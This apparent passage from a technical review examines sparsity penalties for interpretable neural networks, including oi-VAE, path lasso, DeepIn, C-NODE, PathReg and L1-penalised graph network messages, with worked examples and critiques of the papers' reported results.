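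Ainsworth and colleagues note that fitting separate approximate distributions for s and w doesn't give true zeros, so they first integrate s out, then apply the shrinkage step to the latent-to-group matrices and train everything else with Adam. A standard normal prior on the generators' weights discourages the model from evading the penalty by rescaling. The zeros come from looking for the single best w. The prior is continuous and gives an exact zero no probability, so a zero column is not evidence that the edge is probably absent.

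### What the latents of a walking person look like

The first test used noisy 8×8 images, each with one bright row. With each row as a group and eight latents, every latent ended up connected to exactly one row. With 16 latents, the penalty removed the unneeded ones. In the eight-latent test, training and test errors were nearly the same with the penalty (λ = 1) as without it (λ = 0), so the penalty produced the one-row-per-latent pattern, which fitting the data did not require.

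The motion-capture test used recordings of one person walking, with 59 joint angles from 29 joints. Ainsworth and colleagues trained on up to ten walks and tried 4, 8 and 16 latents. With more latents, each one covered a smaller part of the body. For the model with 16 latents, they list the three joints that each latent influences most, judged by the column lengths. Some of the entries are:

| Latent | Three most strongly influenced joints |
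|---|---|
| 1 | left foot, left lower leg, left upper leg |
| 2 and 10 | head, upper neck, lower neck |
| 6, 11 and 14 | upper back, thorax, lower back (in varying order) |
| 7 | left hand, left thumb, upper back |
| 9 | right lower arm, right wrist, right upper arm |
| 12 | left upper leg, right foot, root |

Most of the groups make anatomical sense, even though the model was not given a skeleton. However, there is no ground-truth mapping from latents to joints to check them against.

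The gains in fit are less clear. On a held-out ordinary walk, the oi-VAE with 16 latents had a log-likelihood of −188 after training on two walks, compared with −251 for a plain VAE. After training on ten walks, the plain VAE scored slightly higher, 114 to 108. On a brisk walk, after training on one walk, the oi-VAE scored about −199,000 and the VAE about −724,000, which Ainsworth and colleagues call a dramatic improvement. But both models fell to about −19.3 million with ten training walks, so neither had learned brisk walking. The plain VAE also lacks the separate generators, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

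Another experiment applied the oi-VAE to magnetic recordings of one person's brain activity during a listening task. The data contained signals from 44 brain regions, and the model had 20 latents. One latent matched the dorsal attention network and another the default mode network, both already known in neuroscience. The three latents with the largest total weights were harder to interpret. Picking out two recognisable latents from 20 after training is weak evidence that the others are meaningful.

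The penalty also applies only to the generator. The motion-capture model has a dense encoder, so a "head" latent can take its value partly from the legs. An edge from the latent to the head shows what changing the latent does, but not that the latent measures the head.

### Removing every path between two variables

Allerbo and Jörnsten's path lasso penalises both halves of an autoencoder and doesn't need groups of outputs chosen in advance. It treats all the paths between an input and a latent as one group and shrinks the product of the weights along each path by a common factor. Training then requires new weights that match the shrunken products, which are hard to find because each weight lies on many paths. One of their encoders, with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and four latents, has 20,000 paths but only 5,200 weights.

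Allerbo and Jörnsten therefore add up the shrunken absolute path products for each pair of endpoints, which leaves 400 equations. Starting from the current weights, they look for non-negative weight matrices whose product gives these sums, then restore the signs. This factorisation is the slowest part of training.

In the autoencoder, the group for input i and latent j also contains the paths from latent j to the reconstruction of input i. Setting the group to zero therefore removes the connection in both directions. A second penalty sums the squares of the latents' total connection strengths, to spread the connections among the latents. For two latents, this penalty is 16 if the totals are 4 and 0, but only 8 if both are 2.

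The baselines include an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on individual weights and sparse PCA, a linear method in which each latent is a weighted sum of a few inputs. Scores are R² on test data, the share of variance that the reconstruction explains. The sparse methods kept about the same number of connections, and the dense autoencoder kept all its connections.

| Data | Connections kept | Path lasso | L1 on weights | Sparse PCA | Dense autoencoder |
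|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy clusters, 2 latents | 4 of 8 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Newsgroup posts, 2 latents | 9–11 of 200 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.24 |
| Newsgroup posts, 4 latents | 46–47 of 400 | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Newsgroup posts, 25 latents | 102–104 of 2,500 | 0.55 | 0.069 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Faces, 5 latents | about 3,770 of 15,000 | 0.57 | 0.44 | −1.2 | 0.73 |

L1 does badly because removing one connection in the newsgroup encoder requires breaking 50 separate paths, and the penalty gives no reward for breaking the last of them. With two or four latents available, the L1 network used only one. Path lasso's advantage in these cases may come partly from its second penalty, which the L1 network lacked.

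A newer approach penalises a latent's effect directly. The VAE in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) has a sparsity penalty on the generator's Jacobian, so that each latent affects few decoded features.

### A collapse during training

Bernaerts, Berens and Kobak (2020) ran into a practical problem with group LASSO in *Sparse bottleneck neural networks for exploratory non-linear visualization of Patch-seq data*. Patch-seq measures both a neuron's gene expression and its electrical behaviour. Their network compresses the expression of 1,000 genes into 2 or 64 latents, then uses these to predict the electrical properties and reconstruct the gene expression. The penalty treats all the weights from a gene to the first layer as one group.

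Performance improved for roughly ten epochs (passes through the data) and then fell sharply. The fit to the training data got worse too, so overfitting can't explain the fall. The total loss kept falling while the prediction error rose. Bernaerts and colleagues speculate that the optimiser first mainly reduced the prediction error and then mainly reduced the penalty. This is plausible, since the gradient of a group LASSO penalty stays the same size however small a group gets, while the gradient of the prediction error shrinks as the fit improves. They saw the same sharp fall in performance with an ordinary L1 penalty.

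Performance then recovered slowly under the penalty, so they used it only to rank the genes. They trained with it until the network settled, kept the 25 genes with the longest weight groups, deleted the rest, and trained again without it. On 1,213 neurons from mouse motor cortex, the final network reached a cross-validated R² of 0.40, compared with 0.35 for a linear model, both with two latents. The ranking was useful only if the penalty was strong enough. At a strength of 0.0001, all the genes had groups of similar length, so the choice of 25 was arbitrary and the retrained network did badly.

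Anyone who stopped at the low point would have studied a poor predictor. The researchers also chose the number 25, so the network does not show how many genes matter.

### Choosing the latents and the inputs together

*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents DeepIn, a method that determines how many latents to use as well as which inputs. DeepIn predicts the output from the inputs x as g(Bx), where g is a neural network and B is a square matrix. Each row of B defines one latent as a weighted sum of the inputs, and each column holds one input's weights in all the latents.

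The method penalises the length of every row and column of the matrix B. If B has the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, −1), the zero row removes one latent, leaving x₁ + 2x₃ and x₁ − x₃, and the zero column removes the input x₂. Further penalties reduce the size and depth of g. Training uses gradient steps and sets rows and columns to zero when their length falls below a threshold. Every remaining latent can still use every remaining input. Tan and colleagues suggest penalising individual entries as a future extension, partly to make the latents easier to interpret.

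The main theorem about DeepIn is that its probability of finding the smallest sufficient numbers of latents, inputs and network weights approaches one as the sample size grows. The theorem allows the number of candidate inputs to grow exponentially with a power of the sample size, but it assumes that real effects are above a minimum strength and that the penalties are within a certain range. The formal definition of success compares only the numbers of latents, inputs and weights, so taken literally, the result is weaker than Dinh and Ho's, which requires selecting the right inputs.

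A second theorem bounds the squared prediction error. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound falls as n^(−2β/(d₀+2β)), where n is the sample size, β measures the smoothness of the true function and d₀ is the number of latents. With β = 2 and five latents, ten times as much data cuts the bound by a factor of about 2.8. If the formula used 200 inputs instead of the five latents, the factor would be 1.05.

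In a simulation with 200 uncorrelated inputs and five true latents, DeepIn found 4.4 latents on average. It kept 96% of the relevant inputs and 1% of the irrelevant ones. Luo and Halabi's concave penalty, which had been very selective in their own tests, kept 93% of the relevant inputs and 38% of the irrelevant ones. In Tan and colleagues' own table, with mildly correlated inputs, DeepIn found 91% of the relevant inputs and the competing method LassoNet found 97%, though LassoNet also kept 58% of the irrelevant ones. This contradicts their claim that DeepIn finds more of the relevant inputs than its competitors in all settings.

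DeepIn also includes significance tests, which selection methods for neural networks usually lack. The input test checks whether an input's column of B is zero. The latent test splits the data in two and compares networks with and without a given latent. In simulations, the input test detected nearly all relevant inputs and had a false-alarm rate near the intended 5% for most irrelevant ones. The latent test was less sensitive. With 4,000 samples, its power was above 0.9 for eight of ten latents and about 0.1 for the other two.

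On data from 295 participants in an Alzheimer's study, DeepIn predicted a cognitive score from 192 preselected genes. Its relative error was 0.42, against 0.43 for an ordinary network, a difference well within the variation between runs. It kept 139 genes on average, with a standard deviation of 44. Ten runs had 64 genes in common, whereas random selections of that many genes would have shared about seven at most. But 14 of the 64 genes had p-values above 0.05, five of them above 0.99, so a gene can evidently be selected in every run without having a detectable effect. Results were steadier on 52,397 blog posts, where DeepIn kept about 31 of 280 inputs and 11 latents, with standard deviations of 4 and 2.

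### Rotating the latents and repeating the run

Which outputs a latent drives depends on how the latents are defined. Suppose z₁ feeds output A, z₂ feeds output B, and both weights are 1. Define new latents u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are also independent with variance 1, and a generator that uses them can make the same predictions. But each new latent feeds both outputs, with weights of ±0.71, so there are four edges instead of two.

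The penalty is 2 for the original latents and 2.83 for the rotated ones, so minimizing it selects the sparser map. This does not work when both latents feed the same group. Suppose their columns in that group's latent-to-group matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotation changes them to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), but every column still has length 1, so the penalty remains 2. If the columns were (3, 0) and (0, 1), the rotation would raise the penalty from 4 to 4.47. The penalty would then distinguish the two pairs of axes, but both pairs would have the same edges.

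Some latents in the walking model may be in this situation. Latents 6, 11 and 14 share the same top three joints, as do latents 2 and 10. It seems safe to say that latents 6, 11 and 14 together move the trunk. Interpreting latent 14 on its own would require evidence that it keeps its direction when the model is retrained. In *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) point out that the oi-VAE paper did not study whether the latents are unique. They prove uniqueness, up to reordering the latents and rescaling each one, possibly nonlinearly, for a related model in which each latent has at least two outputs that depend on it alone.

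DeepIn's input test avoids the problem because mixing the rows of B changes what each latent means but leaves zero columns at zero. Whether an input matters at all is therefore better defined than which latent it belongs to. Tan and colleagues still have to fix a normalised version of B to derive the test, because B itself is not unique.

Changing the number of latents can also change what each one represents. In Allerbo and Jörnsten's newsgroup model with two latents, one latent has hockey words at its negative end and "space" at its positive end. With four latents, hockey words share a latent with words about computer windows, and "space" has its own latent. The topics are recognisable in both models, but their pairing has little to do with the posts.

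Bernaerts and colleagues trained their two-latent network ten times on the same motor-cortex data with different random starting weights. Each run selected 25 genes, but only *Pvalb* and *Gad1* were selected in all ten, and any two runs shared 13 genes on average. The two-dimensional maps of the neurons still looked much the same, because many genes carry overlapping information and the network can build similar latents from different genes. Restricting the candidates to 423 ion-channel genes raised the number selected in every run from 2 to 13 but modestly reduced accuracy. A 64-latent network was also more stable, with 16 genes selected in every run, although the paper gives this figure for motor cortex in one place and for visual cortex in another.

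Latents can vary between runs even when the inputs are fixed. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) trained several kinds of VAE repeatedly and scored how cleanly their latents separated the known factors behind simple images. Across random seeds on the same dataset, the score ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 for the β-VAE and from 0.096 to 0.314 for DIP-VAE-II. It varied little for the standard VAE, β-TC-VAE and FactorVAE.

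*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that individual unstable latents in sparse autoencoders rarely reappear under a new seed, but the space spanned by their output directions does. This resembles the rotation example, so comparing these spaces between runs is a fairer test of a latent-to-output map than matching latents one by one, which would count a harmless rotation as a failure.

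## Neural differential equations with few weights but many dependencies

A penalty can set most of a network's weights to zero without removing a single dependency. Aliee, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity in Continuous-Depth Neural Networks*, compared penalties on weights with penalties on dependencies, using one simulated system and two kinds of real data. (They call dependency sparsity "feature sparsity".)

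The models are neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), in which a network f computes each variable's rate of change from the current values of all the variables. Starting from the first observation, a numerical solver follows these rates in small steps to produce a predicted trajectory. Training adjusts the weights of f to bring this trajectory closer to the observed one. Because time is continuous, the observations don't have to be evenly spaced. In the second-order version, f computes accelerations from positions and velocities.

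An edge from Xⱼ to Xᵢ means that the rate f computes for Xᵢ depends directly on Xⱼ. If X₁ drives X₂ and X₂ drives X₃, changing the starting value of X₁ will eventually change X₃, but the graph has no edge from X₁ to X₃.

### Eight weights and sixteen dependencies

A network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, for example, has 32 weights. In the "hub" pattern, all inputs feed one hidden unit, that unit feeds all outputs, and all other weights are zero. In the "parallel" pattern, each input feeds its own hidden unit, which feeds one output. In the "block" pattern, two inputs connect fully to two outputs through two hidden units, and the other half of the network is connected the same way.

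| Pattern | Non-zero weights | Paths | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Parallel | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Block | 16 | 16 | 8 |

In the hub network, 75% of the weights are zero, but every output still depends on every input. The block network has twice as many nonzero weights but half as many dependencies. *Sparse Flows* (2021) had already pruned neural ODEs by repeatedly deleting weights and retraining, but a method that only counts weights can't distinguish the hub from the parallel pattern.

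### The path matrix

The C-NODE method, from Aliee, Theis and Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond Predictions in Neural ODEs*, penalises paths instead. Write the weights of a network with L hidden layers as W¹, …, W^(L+1). Without biases and activation functions, the network computes f(X) = AX, where

A = W^(L+1) ··· W¹

The entry Aᵢⱼ sums the products of the weights along all paths from input j to output i, and it is zero exactly when the output does not depend on the input. An L1 penalty on A therefore discourages dependencies.

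With activation functions, the chain rule puts a diagonal matrix of slopes between each pair of weight matrices. For ReLU, tanh and the ELU function that Aliee and colleagues use, these slopes lie between 0 and 1. The slopes can therefore shrink the contribution of a path but never enlarge it, and every entry of the Jacobian J satisfies

|Jᵢⱼ| ≤ (|W^(L+1)| ··· |W¹|)ᵢⱼ

where |W| means taking the absolute value of each entry.

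Here is a network with three inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

W¹ has the rows (1, −2, 0) and (0, 2, 3)

W² has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1)

The first row of |W²||W¹| is 2·(1, 2, 0) = (2, 4, 0), and the second is (1, 2, 0) + (0, 2, 3) = (1, 4, 3). The only zero is in the first row and third column, so y₁ cannot depend on x₃.

Without absolute values, an entry of A can be zero in a nonlinear network even when the output depends on the input. The second row of the ordinary product W²W¹ is (1, 0, 3), yet y₂ depends on x₂, since with ReLU units and x₁ = x₃ = 0, y₂ = ReLU(−2x₂) + ReLU(2x₂) = 2|x₂|. Aliee, Theis and Kilbertus define A without absolute values and state that a zero entry rules out a dependency in nonlinear networks too, which this example contradicts. The 2022 paper avoids the problem by taking absolute values.

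The number of non-zero entries in the path matrix is only an upper bound on the number of dependencies, since a path of non-zero weights can exist without a dependency. Aliee and colleagues also describe the sum of the entries as an upper bound, but that isn't quite right. A single path with two weights of 0.1 can produce a dependency while adding only 0.01 to the sum.

C-NODE adds this sum to the training loss. (Path lasso uses the square root of the summed squares instead.) The researchers count entries below 0.00001 as zero.

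### Random gates and PathReg

The L0 method multiplies each weight by a random gate z. Training draws a number s from a smooth distribution that extends slightly below 0 and above 1, then clips it:

z = min(1, max(0, s))

If s = −0.05, the gate is 0 and the weight has no effect. If s = 0.4, the gate multiplies the weight by 0.4, and if s = 1.05, the weight stays the same. The penalty adds up the probability that s is positive for each weight. It doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so it doesn't shrink them.

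PathReg, the new method in the 2022 paper, applies such gates to paths. A path is open only if all its gates are open, and with independent gates the probability of this is the product of their probabilities. Replacing each |W| in the path matrix by a matrix G of gate probabilities gives

A_z = G^(L+1) ··· G¹

Each entry of A_z is the expected number of open paths between one input and one output. Suppose the gates of the example network have these probabilities:

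G¹ has the rows (0.9, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.8)

G² has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.2)

Then A_z has the rows (0.9, 0.5, 0) and (0.45, 0.27, 0.16). The entry for x₂ and y₂ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.27. The penalty is the sum of all the entries, 2.28. If the probability that the gate from x₁ to the first hidden unit is open rises by 0.1, the penalty rises by 0.15, because that unit feeds both outputs. The same change to the gate from x₃ to the second hidden unit raises the penalty by only 0.02. The plain L0 penalty would rise by 0.1 in both cases.

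PathReg therefore penalizes gates most when many likely paths share them. With all remaining gates open, the L0 penalty is 8 for both the hub and the parallel network, while PathReg's is 16 for the hub and 4 for the parallel network. But PathReg also gives the block network a penalty of 16, because it counts paths and some pairs of variables are connected by two.

Clipping the gates produces exact zeros, so PathReg doesn't need C-NODE's threshold. But the full training objective also includes the C-NODE penalty, which brings back some shrinkage.

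### LassoNet and separate networks

LassoNet adds a direct linear connection from every input to every output and puts an L1 penalty on these connections. It also limits each input's weights into the first hidden layer to at most ρ times the length of its vector of direct weights. An input whose direct weights are all zero therefore can't affect the hidden layer. With ρ = 0 the model is an ordinary linear LASSO, and a very large ρ removes the restriction.

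LassoNet selects inputs well when there is one output. A neural ODE has as many outputs as variables, and an input with a direct connection to any one output is allowed into the shared hidden layer, through which it can affect all of them. Most variables affect at least their own rate of change, so LassoNet can rarely remove any. The direct connection can go inside the differential equation ("inner" LassoNet) or after the solver ("outer" LassoNet).

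The group LASSO version avoids the sharing problem by training one network per output, as neural Granger causality does, but Aliee and colleagues couldn't scale it to their two real datasets.

### A system with known equations

The simulated system has three variables. One dot marks a velocity and two dots an acceleration:

Ẍ₀ = −1.5X₀ − 0.5Ẋ₀

Ẍ₁ = −2.7X₁ − Ẋ₁

Ẍ₂ = −2X₂ − Ẋ₀ − Ẋ₁ − 0.1Ẋ₂

Each of the three positions and three velocities could affect each of the three accelerations, so there are 18 possible edges, and eight are real. The errors below are mean squared errors in units of 10⁻⁴. Extrapolation means continuing the trajectory beyond the training period.

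| Model | Training error | Extrapolation error | Zero dependencies | Zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.3 | 32 | 47.9% | 11.1% |
| L0 | 190 | 330 | 0.0% | 49.6% |
| C-NODE | 0.66 | 4.1 | 75.5% | 16.7% |
| PathReg | 0.63 | 3.9 | 75.5% | 35.2% |
| LassoNet | 84 | 400 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Group LASSO | 0.88 | 15 | 61.1% | 6.0% |

L0 removed half the weights but no dependencies, as in the hub network. It also fitted the data very badly, so the models being compared are not equally good. C-NODE and PathReg extrapolated about eight times better than the unpenalised network. Aliee and colleagues report, based on the matrix of coefficients each model learned, that only these two recovered the true equations. They add that the comparison with group LASSO isn't entirely fair, because they had to adapt a method designed for first-order equations.

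The percentages for dependencies are hard to reconcile with the equations, in which ten of the 18 possible edges (56%) are absent. A figure of 75.5% would leave four or five edges instead of eight. The 47.9% for the unpenalised network is also surprisingly high. The paper doesn't explain these numbers, so they can't be used to count edges.

Aliee, Theis and Kilbertus tested C-NODE on larger simulated linear systems, adding noise and dropping observations at random. They scored the inferred dependencies as one minus the ratio of the structural Hamming distance to the number of possible edges. With ten variables, the score was 0.97 on clean, regular data and 0.78 with noise of standard deviation 0.1. When they also dropped 70% of the observations, the score fell to 0.50, and C-NODE reported about half of the absent edges as present. So a penalty on dependencies does not protect against false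 edges when the data are poor.

After training the model on undisturbed data, they also tested interventions by holding one variable fixed in both the simulator and the model. In the linear system, the model correctly predicted that X₁ would stay the same when they fixed X₀. This is better evidence than a good forecast, because a model with a false edge from X₀ to X₁ would normally have failed this test.

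For nonlinear systems, they plotted the network's derivatives over time. In their predator–prey example, the first equation is Ẋ₀ = −αX₀ − βX₀X₁. They say its derivative with respect to X₁ is −βX₁ and that the learned derivative closely resembles X₁, but the correct derivative is −βX₀. Either the text mislabels the curves or the network learned a dependency of the wrong shape, so the plot does not confirm, as they believe it does, that the network learned the correct dependency.

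### Human motion capture

The motion data contain the three coordinates of 31 points on a person's body, or 93 variables. Aliee and colleagues trained models on 100 frames each of walking, waving and golfing, and tested the walking and golfing models on other recordings of the same activity. Test errors are in units of 10⁻³, and the percentages are averages over the three motions.

| Model | Walking, test error | Golfing, test error | Zero dependencies | Zero weights |
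|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| L0 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 8% | 17% |
| C-NODE | 2.7 | 2.8 | 25% | 56% |
| PathReg | 2.0 | 2.7 | 71% | 84% |
| LassoNet (outer) | 8.5 | 0.48 | 57% | 57% |

PathReg has by far the sparsest weights and dependencies without losing accuracy. Aliee and colleagues say it also has the lowest errors, but LassoNet's error on golfing is less than a fifth of PathReg's. The inner version of LassoNet, which they leave out of the main comparison, has the lowest error on walking, 1.2. LassoNet's sparsity has a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, so it probably removed nearly everything in some runs and almost nothing in others. LassoNet's dependency percentage counts whole inputs, whereas the other models' percentages count pairs of variables.

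The PathReg graph for waving with the left hand has edges only among points on the left arm. Its golfing graph connects the two arms, and few edges involve the legs. The unpenalised and L0 graphs are dense, while LassoNet's are sometimes sparse but follow no recognisable pattern of joints.

These graphs look sensible, but part of the test is easy. A leg that hardly moves during a wave has accelerations near zero, which the model can predict without any inputs. A missing edge to the leg may therefore show only that the leg kept still in that recording. A harder test would check which edges remain among the joints that move, but nobody has a true graph for those joints.

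### Blood formation

The third dataset contains gene expression measurements from single cells in human bone marrow, where stem cells develop into several kinds of blood cell. Measuring a cell destroys it, so no cell can be followed over time. Aliee and colleagues ordered the cells by similarity, starting from the stem cells, and used each cell's place in this order as its time. They trained on 529 genes from one batch of samples and tested on four other batches from different donors and sites.

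| Model | Error, training batch | Errors, other batches | Zero weights | Zero dependencies | Zeros among "spurious" edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.033 | 0.22–1.56 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L0 | 0.035 | 0.026–0.075 | 84.3% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| C-NODE | 0.033 | 0.025–0.079 | 50.7% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| PathReg | 0.035 | 0.025–0.072 | 81.1% | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| LassoNet (inner) | 0.051 | 0.030–0.081 | 67.1% | 32.7% | 33.6% |

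All the penalties helped greatly on new batches. The unpenalised model's errors varied so much between runs that some runs may have been fine while others failed completely.

To define "spurious", Aliee and colleagues listed which genes are plausibly regulated by which transcription factors, proteins that regulate genes by binding to DNA. The list links a factor to a target gene if the factor's binding pattern occurs in a stretch of accessible DNA near that gene, and if the factor, the stretch and the gene all stand out in the relevant cell type. It contains 113 factors and 365 possible targets. They counted interactions between target genes as spurious when no such link supported them. They caution that this definition may not capture every kind of spurious association. It may also count a real regulatory effect as spurious if the list omits it. Their main text nevertheless describes the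 removed edges as pairs "known to not directly causally influence each other", which is a stronger claim than the definition supports.

PathReg removed 89.5% of the spurious edges (last column) and 88.4% of all edges (the column before it). Deleting edges at random would remove both at the same rate, so PathReg's removal rate for spurious edges is only about one percentage point better than chance, and L0's is about two points better. Both methods kept several factors known to matter in red blood cells, including GATA1 and RUNX1, but picking out familiar names from a list of 113 is weak evidence that the rest of the graph is right.

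L0 also removed most dependencies here, unlike in the other two experiments. Zeros scattered at random would have left most dependencies in place. If the two hidden layers had 100 units each, the larger of the two sizes Aliee and colleagues used, there would be 10,000 paths between any two genes. With 84% of the weights set to zero at random, about 39 of those paths would still have no zero weights. The zeros must therefore be concentrated on particular genes or hidden units. Sparse weights can produce sparse dependencies, depending on where the zeros are.

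Aliee and colleagues conclude that weight sparsity improves generalisation with noisy or irregularly sampled data but does not prevent spurious dependencies, whereas dependency sparsity can help recover sparse true dynamics. The simulated system and the motion data support the claim about spurious dependencies. The evidence on noise comes mainly from the cell data, where L0 removed dependencies along with weights, so that experiment can't show which kind of sparsity helped. The evidence that dependency sparsity helps recover true dynamics comes from only one system, which has three variables.

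PathReg did less well in a later comparison, *Pruning neural network models for gene regulatory dynamics* (Hossain, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a competing method that uses existing biological knowledge to decide which weights to delete. Hossain and colleagues judge that C-NODE and PathReg are not yet sparse enough to capture the relevant biology. On breast-cancer data, PathReg removed only 14% of the weights and scored 50.2% for biological interpretability, against 50.0% for the unpruned model. The pruning method from *Sparse Flows* removed 96% of the weights and had a slightly lower prediction error than either PathReg or the unpruned model, but it scored 49.7% for interpretability, so a very sparse network can evidently predict well without matching the known biology any better than a full one.

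### Several equations for one trajectory

Even a perfect optimiser with noise-free data might find the wrong edges, because different equations can produce the same trajectory. Suppose the true rule is Ẋ₃ = X₁, and X₁ and X₂ are constant at 2 and 4. Then Ẋ₃ = 0.5X₂ fits the trajectory equally well. Its L1 penalty is 0.5 instead of 1, so minimising the penalty selects the wrong edge.

Such cases become common in sparse systems. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, studied linear systems in which each possible edge, including a variable's edge to itself, is absent with probability p. If two variables have no incoming edges at all, both stay constant, and no single trajectory can determine the system. With n variables, the probability of this is

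1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − n·pⁿ(1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹

For ten variables, this is about 0.004% when half the edges are absent, 29% when 80% are absent, and 91% when 90% are absent. These are lower bounds because other patterns of zeros can also make a system impossible to identify.

Aliee, Theis and Kilbertus proved in 2021 that a sparsity penalty doesn't guarantee a unique answer, but they found no serious obstacle in their experiments. Casolo and colleagues later tested current estimation methods on sparser systems and found that the problem does occur in practice. The estimated trajectories fitted well, but the estimated equations had larger errors when the true system was sparser.

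Trajectories from different starting points can resolve the ambiguity. In the example above, a second run with X₁ = 3 and X₂ = 4 would show that Ẋ₃ follows X₁. Experiments that change individual genes provide similar information. *Interpretable Neural ODEs for Gene Regulatory Network Discovery under Perturbations* (2025) fits a neural ODE called PerturbODE to data from cells in which researchers had raised the activity of chosen transcription factors. PerturbODE had a considerably higher AUPR than the other methods tested when scored against a 79-gene reference network based on measurements of where proteins bind to DNA.

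## L1 on the messages of a graph network that learns physics

The penalties discussed so far act on weights or on gates attached to them. An L1 penalty can also act on the values of the latents, which pushes the network to use few latents. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2020) applies such a penalty to networks that predict how simulated particles move. The simulator computes the true force between each pair of particles, so researchers can compare the latents with the forces they should represent, which was not possible for the walking model.

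### From pairs of particles to accelerations

A graph network makes its prediction in three steps:

1. For each pair of particles, an edge function takes the properties of the receiver and the sender (position, velocity, mass, charge) and computes a vector called a message.
2. The network adds up all the messages that arrive at a particle, component by component.
3. A node function takes this sum and the receiver's own properties and predicts the receiver's acceleration.

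Both functions are ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 300 units, and the model applies the same two to every particle. Every particle sends a message to every other one, so the "edge" in "edge function" is any pair of particles and doesn't show which dependencies the model uses.

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. If two particles pull on a third with forces (3, 1) and (1, −5), the net force is (4, −4), and if the third particle has mass 2, it accelerates at (2, −2). But training compares only the predicted accelerations with the true ones, and each message has 100 components when a force in the plane needs two, so the messages can encode almost anything.

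The L1 version adds an L1 penalty on the messages to the prediction error, averaged over all pairs and with a strength of 0.01.

### Why a message should be a force

The argument assumes that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and it leaves out mass for simplicity. Write f₁, f₂, … for the true forces on a particle, e₁, e₂, … for the messages, and φ for the node function with the receiver's properties held fixed. Perfect prediction means

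f₁ + f₂ + … = φ(e₁ + e₂ + …)

This also holds when there is only one sender, so f₁ = φ(e₁), f₂ = φ(e₂) and so on. Substituting these into the first equation gives

φ(e₁) + φ(e₂) + … = φ(e₁ + e₂ + …)

Any reasonably smooth function with this property is linear. So if the message has as many components as the force and φ is invertible, each message is a linear transformation of the true force.

A nonlinear encoding of the forces can fail when messages from several senders are summed. Suppose the edge function sends the square root of a one-dimensional force and the node function squares the sum it receives. This works for one sender, but with forces of 2 and 3, the node function receives √2 + √3 and returns about 9.9 instead of 5.

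In practice, training uses a fixed number of particles, so it does not enforce the assumption that there can be any number of them. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, suggested that with a wide message, the edge function could pass on each sender's properties in separate components and leave the node function to compute the forces. This might fail when another particle is added. They trained networks on systems of four or six bodies in three dimensions and tested them on other numbers of bodies. When messages had more than three components, the error rose sharply as the number of bodies grew. Networks whose messages had two or three components generalized better.

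### Why L1 should leave about as many components as dimensions

Suppose the node function computes a one-dimensional force as 2e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are now two components of one message. The messages (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 6) all produce a force of 6, with L1 norms of 3, 4 and 6. The norm is smallest when the message uses only the component with the larger weight. A force with D dimensions imposes D linear equations on the message, and there is always a solution with the smallest L1 norm that has at most D non-zero components. The dataset as a whole needs at least D components, because a linear function of fewer could not produce forces in every direction.

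This reasoning is weaker than it looks because it considers only one message at a time. For example, suppose a message carries a force in the plane using three components, which the node function multiplies by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). Sending a force of (0.7, 0.7) through the first two components gives an L1 penalty of 1.4, but sending it through the third gives a penalty of only 1. L1 would then favour keeping all three components and using different ones for different directions, so the messages would no longer be linear in the force. The proof therefore applies only to messages of exactly the right width, and experiments are needed to show whether L1 leads a network to that width.

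### How well the messages matched

Cranmer and colleagues simulated four or eight particles in two and three dimensions under six force laws: 1/r, 1/r², electric charge, springs, damped springs, and a force that switches off at short range. They trained four versions of the network on each. The standard version has 100 message components and no penalty on them. The bottleneck version has two or three components, matching the number of dimensions in the simulation. The L1 version is as described above. The KL version uses the VAE's penalty on divergence from a standard normal distribution, which is zero for a component that carries only noise.

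They then took the two or three message components that varied most (for KL, those with the largest divergence) and fitted each as a linear combination of the true force components. A combination is the right thing to test because no direction is special in the simulations. The table shows R².

| Force law and dimensions | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
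| Charge, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Spring, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Spring, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

The values in the L1 column are either almost perfect or close to zero. For charges, L1 does no better than the standard network. Cranmer and colleagues write that L1 gave the highest correlations, but this is not true of the charge rows, and they don't explain the failure. The network may have kept more components than the force has dimensions, so the force could be spread over components that the test left out.

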